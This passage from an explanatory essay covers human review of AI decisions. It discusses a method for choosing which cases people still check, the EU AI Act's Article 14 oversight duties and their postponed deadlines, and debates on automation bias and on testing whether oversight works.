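A company might also start by withdrawing review where the machine is most confident. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which cases people should still see. The organisation sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest review policy that meets it on one set of cases, and then tests that policy unchanged on another set. The second test is necessary because when many policies are compared, the best result is probably due in part to luck.

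Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems that audited patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. So two almost equally accurate systems can need very different amounts of review, depending on how well their wrong answers can be identified. The method also requires an estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, which an organisation should take from its own log instead of assuming that reviewers are always right.

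### What the law requires

An organisation may find that its reviewers do harm but still be legally required to provide human oversight. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act imposes this duty for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

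The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how much human oversight must improve results, and it doesn't exempt machines that do better without oversight. It also doesn't generally require someone to check every case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the machine, but not that a person be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that an overseer can intervene without taking part in each decision. On these readings, a company could replace case-by-case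 review with audits and a tested way to stop the machine.

It would still have to consider the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* says the natural reading of that rule is that a person must be part of the decision, although supervision under Article 14 may protect people better. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. At least two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, even if a test has shown that the second person adds nothing. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

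Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the law demands effective oversight, companies must check whether their measures against automation bias work. Evidence that the measures fail would be a reason to improve the oversight, and might show that the company had broken the law. This would be hard to prove in court, because one bad decision can't show that a reviewer trusted the machine too much, and an experiment after the event would be expensive. They therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses.

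They also warn that suppliers may protect themselves by encouraging people to override too often. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, although a reviewer who distrusts a good machine can do as much damage. A company that follows the rule too eagerly might raise f along with d, and part of the resulting harm would fall on its customers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) avoids this imbalance by defining effective oversight as oversight that reduces harm, including the harm that human intervention causes.

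Regulators could use a checklist or experiments to test whether a company complies with human oversight requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions such as whether the interface reduces automation bias and how the company trains its overseers. A company could give good answers to both without knowing whether its recruiters correct more decisions than they spoil. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) suggest using experiments when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. They acknowledge that experiments are expensive and need expertise that small firms lack, and that the results may not apply to other workplaces.

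EU rules may soon produce some of the data for these tests. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must monitor them after sale, and the European Commission must publish guidance on this by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission could use the guidance to ask for override logs and audits of accepted decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI.

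Others would keep a human override however well the AI performs in tests. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), about diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that patients and clinicians always be able to ask for human review before anyone acts on the AI's output. Reviewing cases on request takes far less work than reviewing every case, but it can't catch an error that neither the patient nor the clinician suspects.

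Keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Green (2022) argues that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval of the justification and the evidence. If tests showed that its human reviewers didn't improve decisions, the agency could no longer cite them as a safeguard and would have to justify the algorithm without them.
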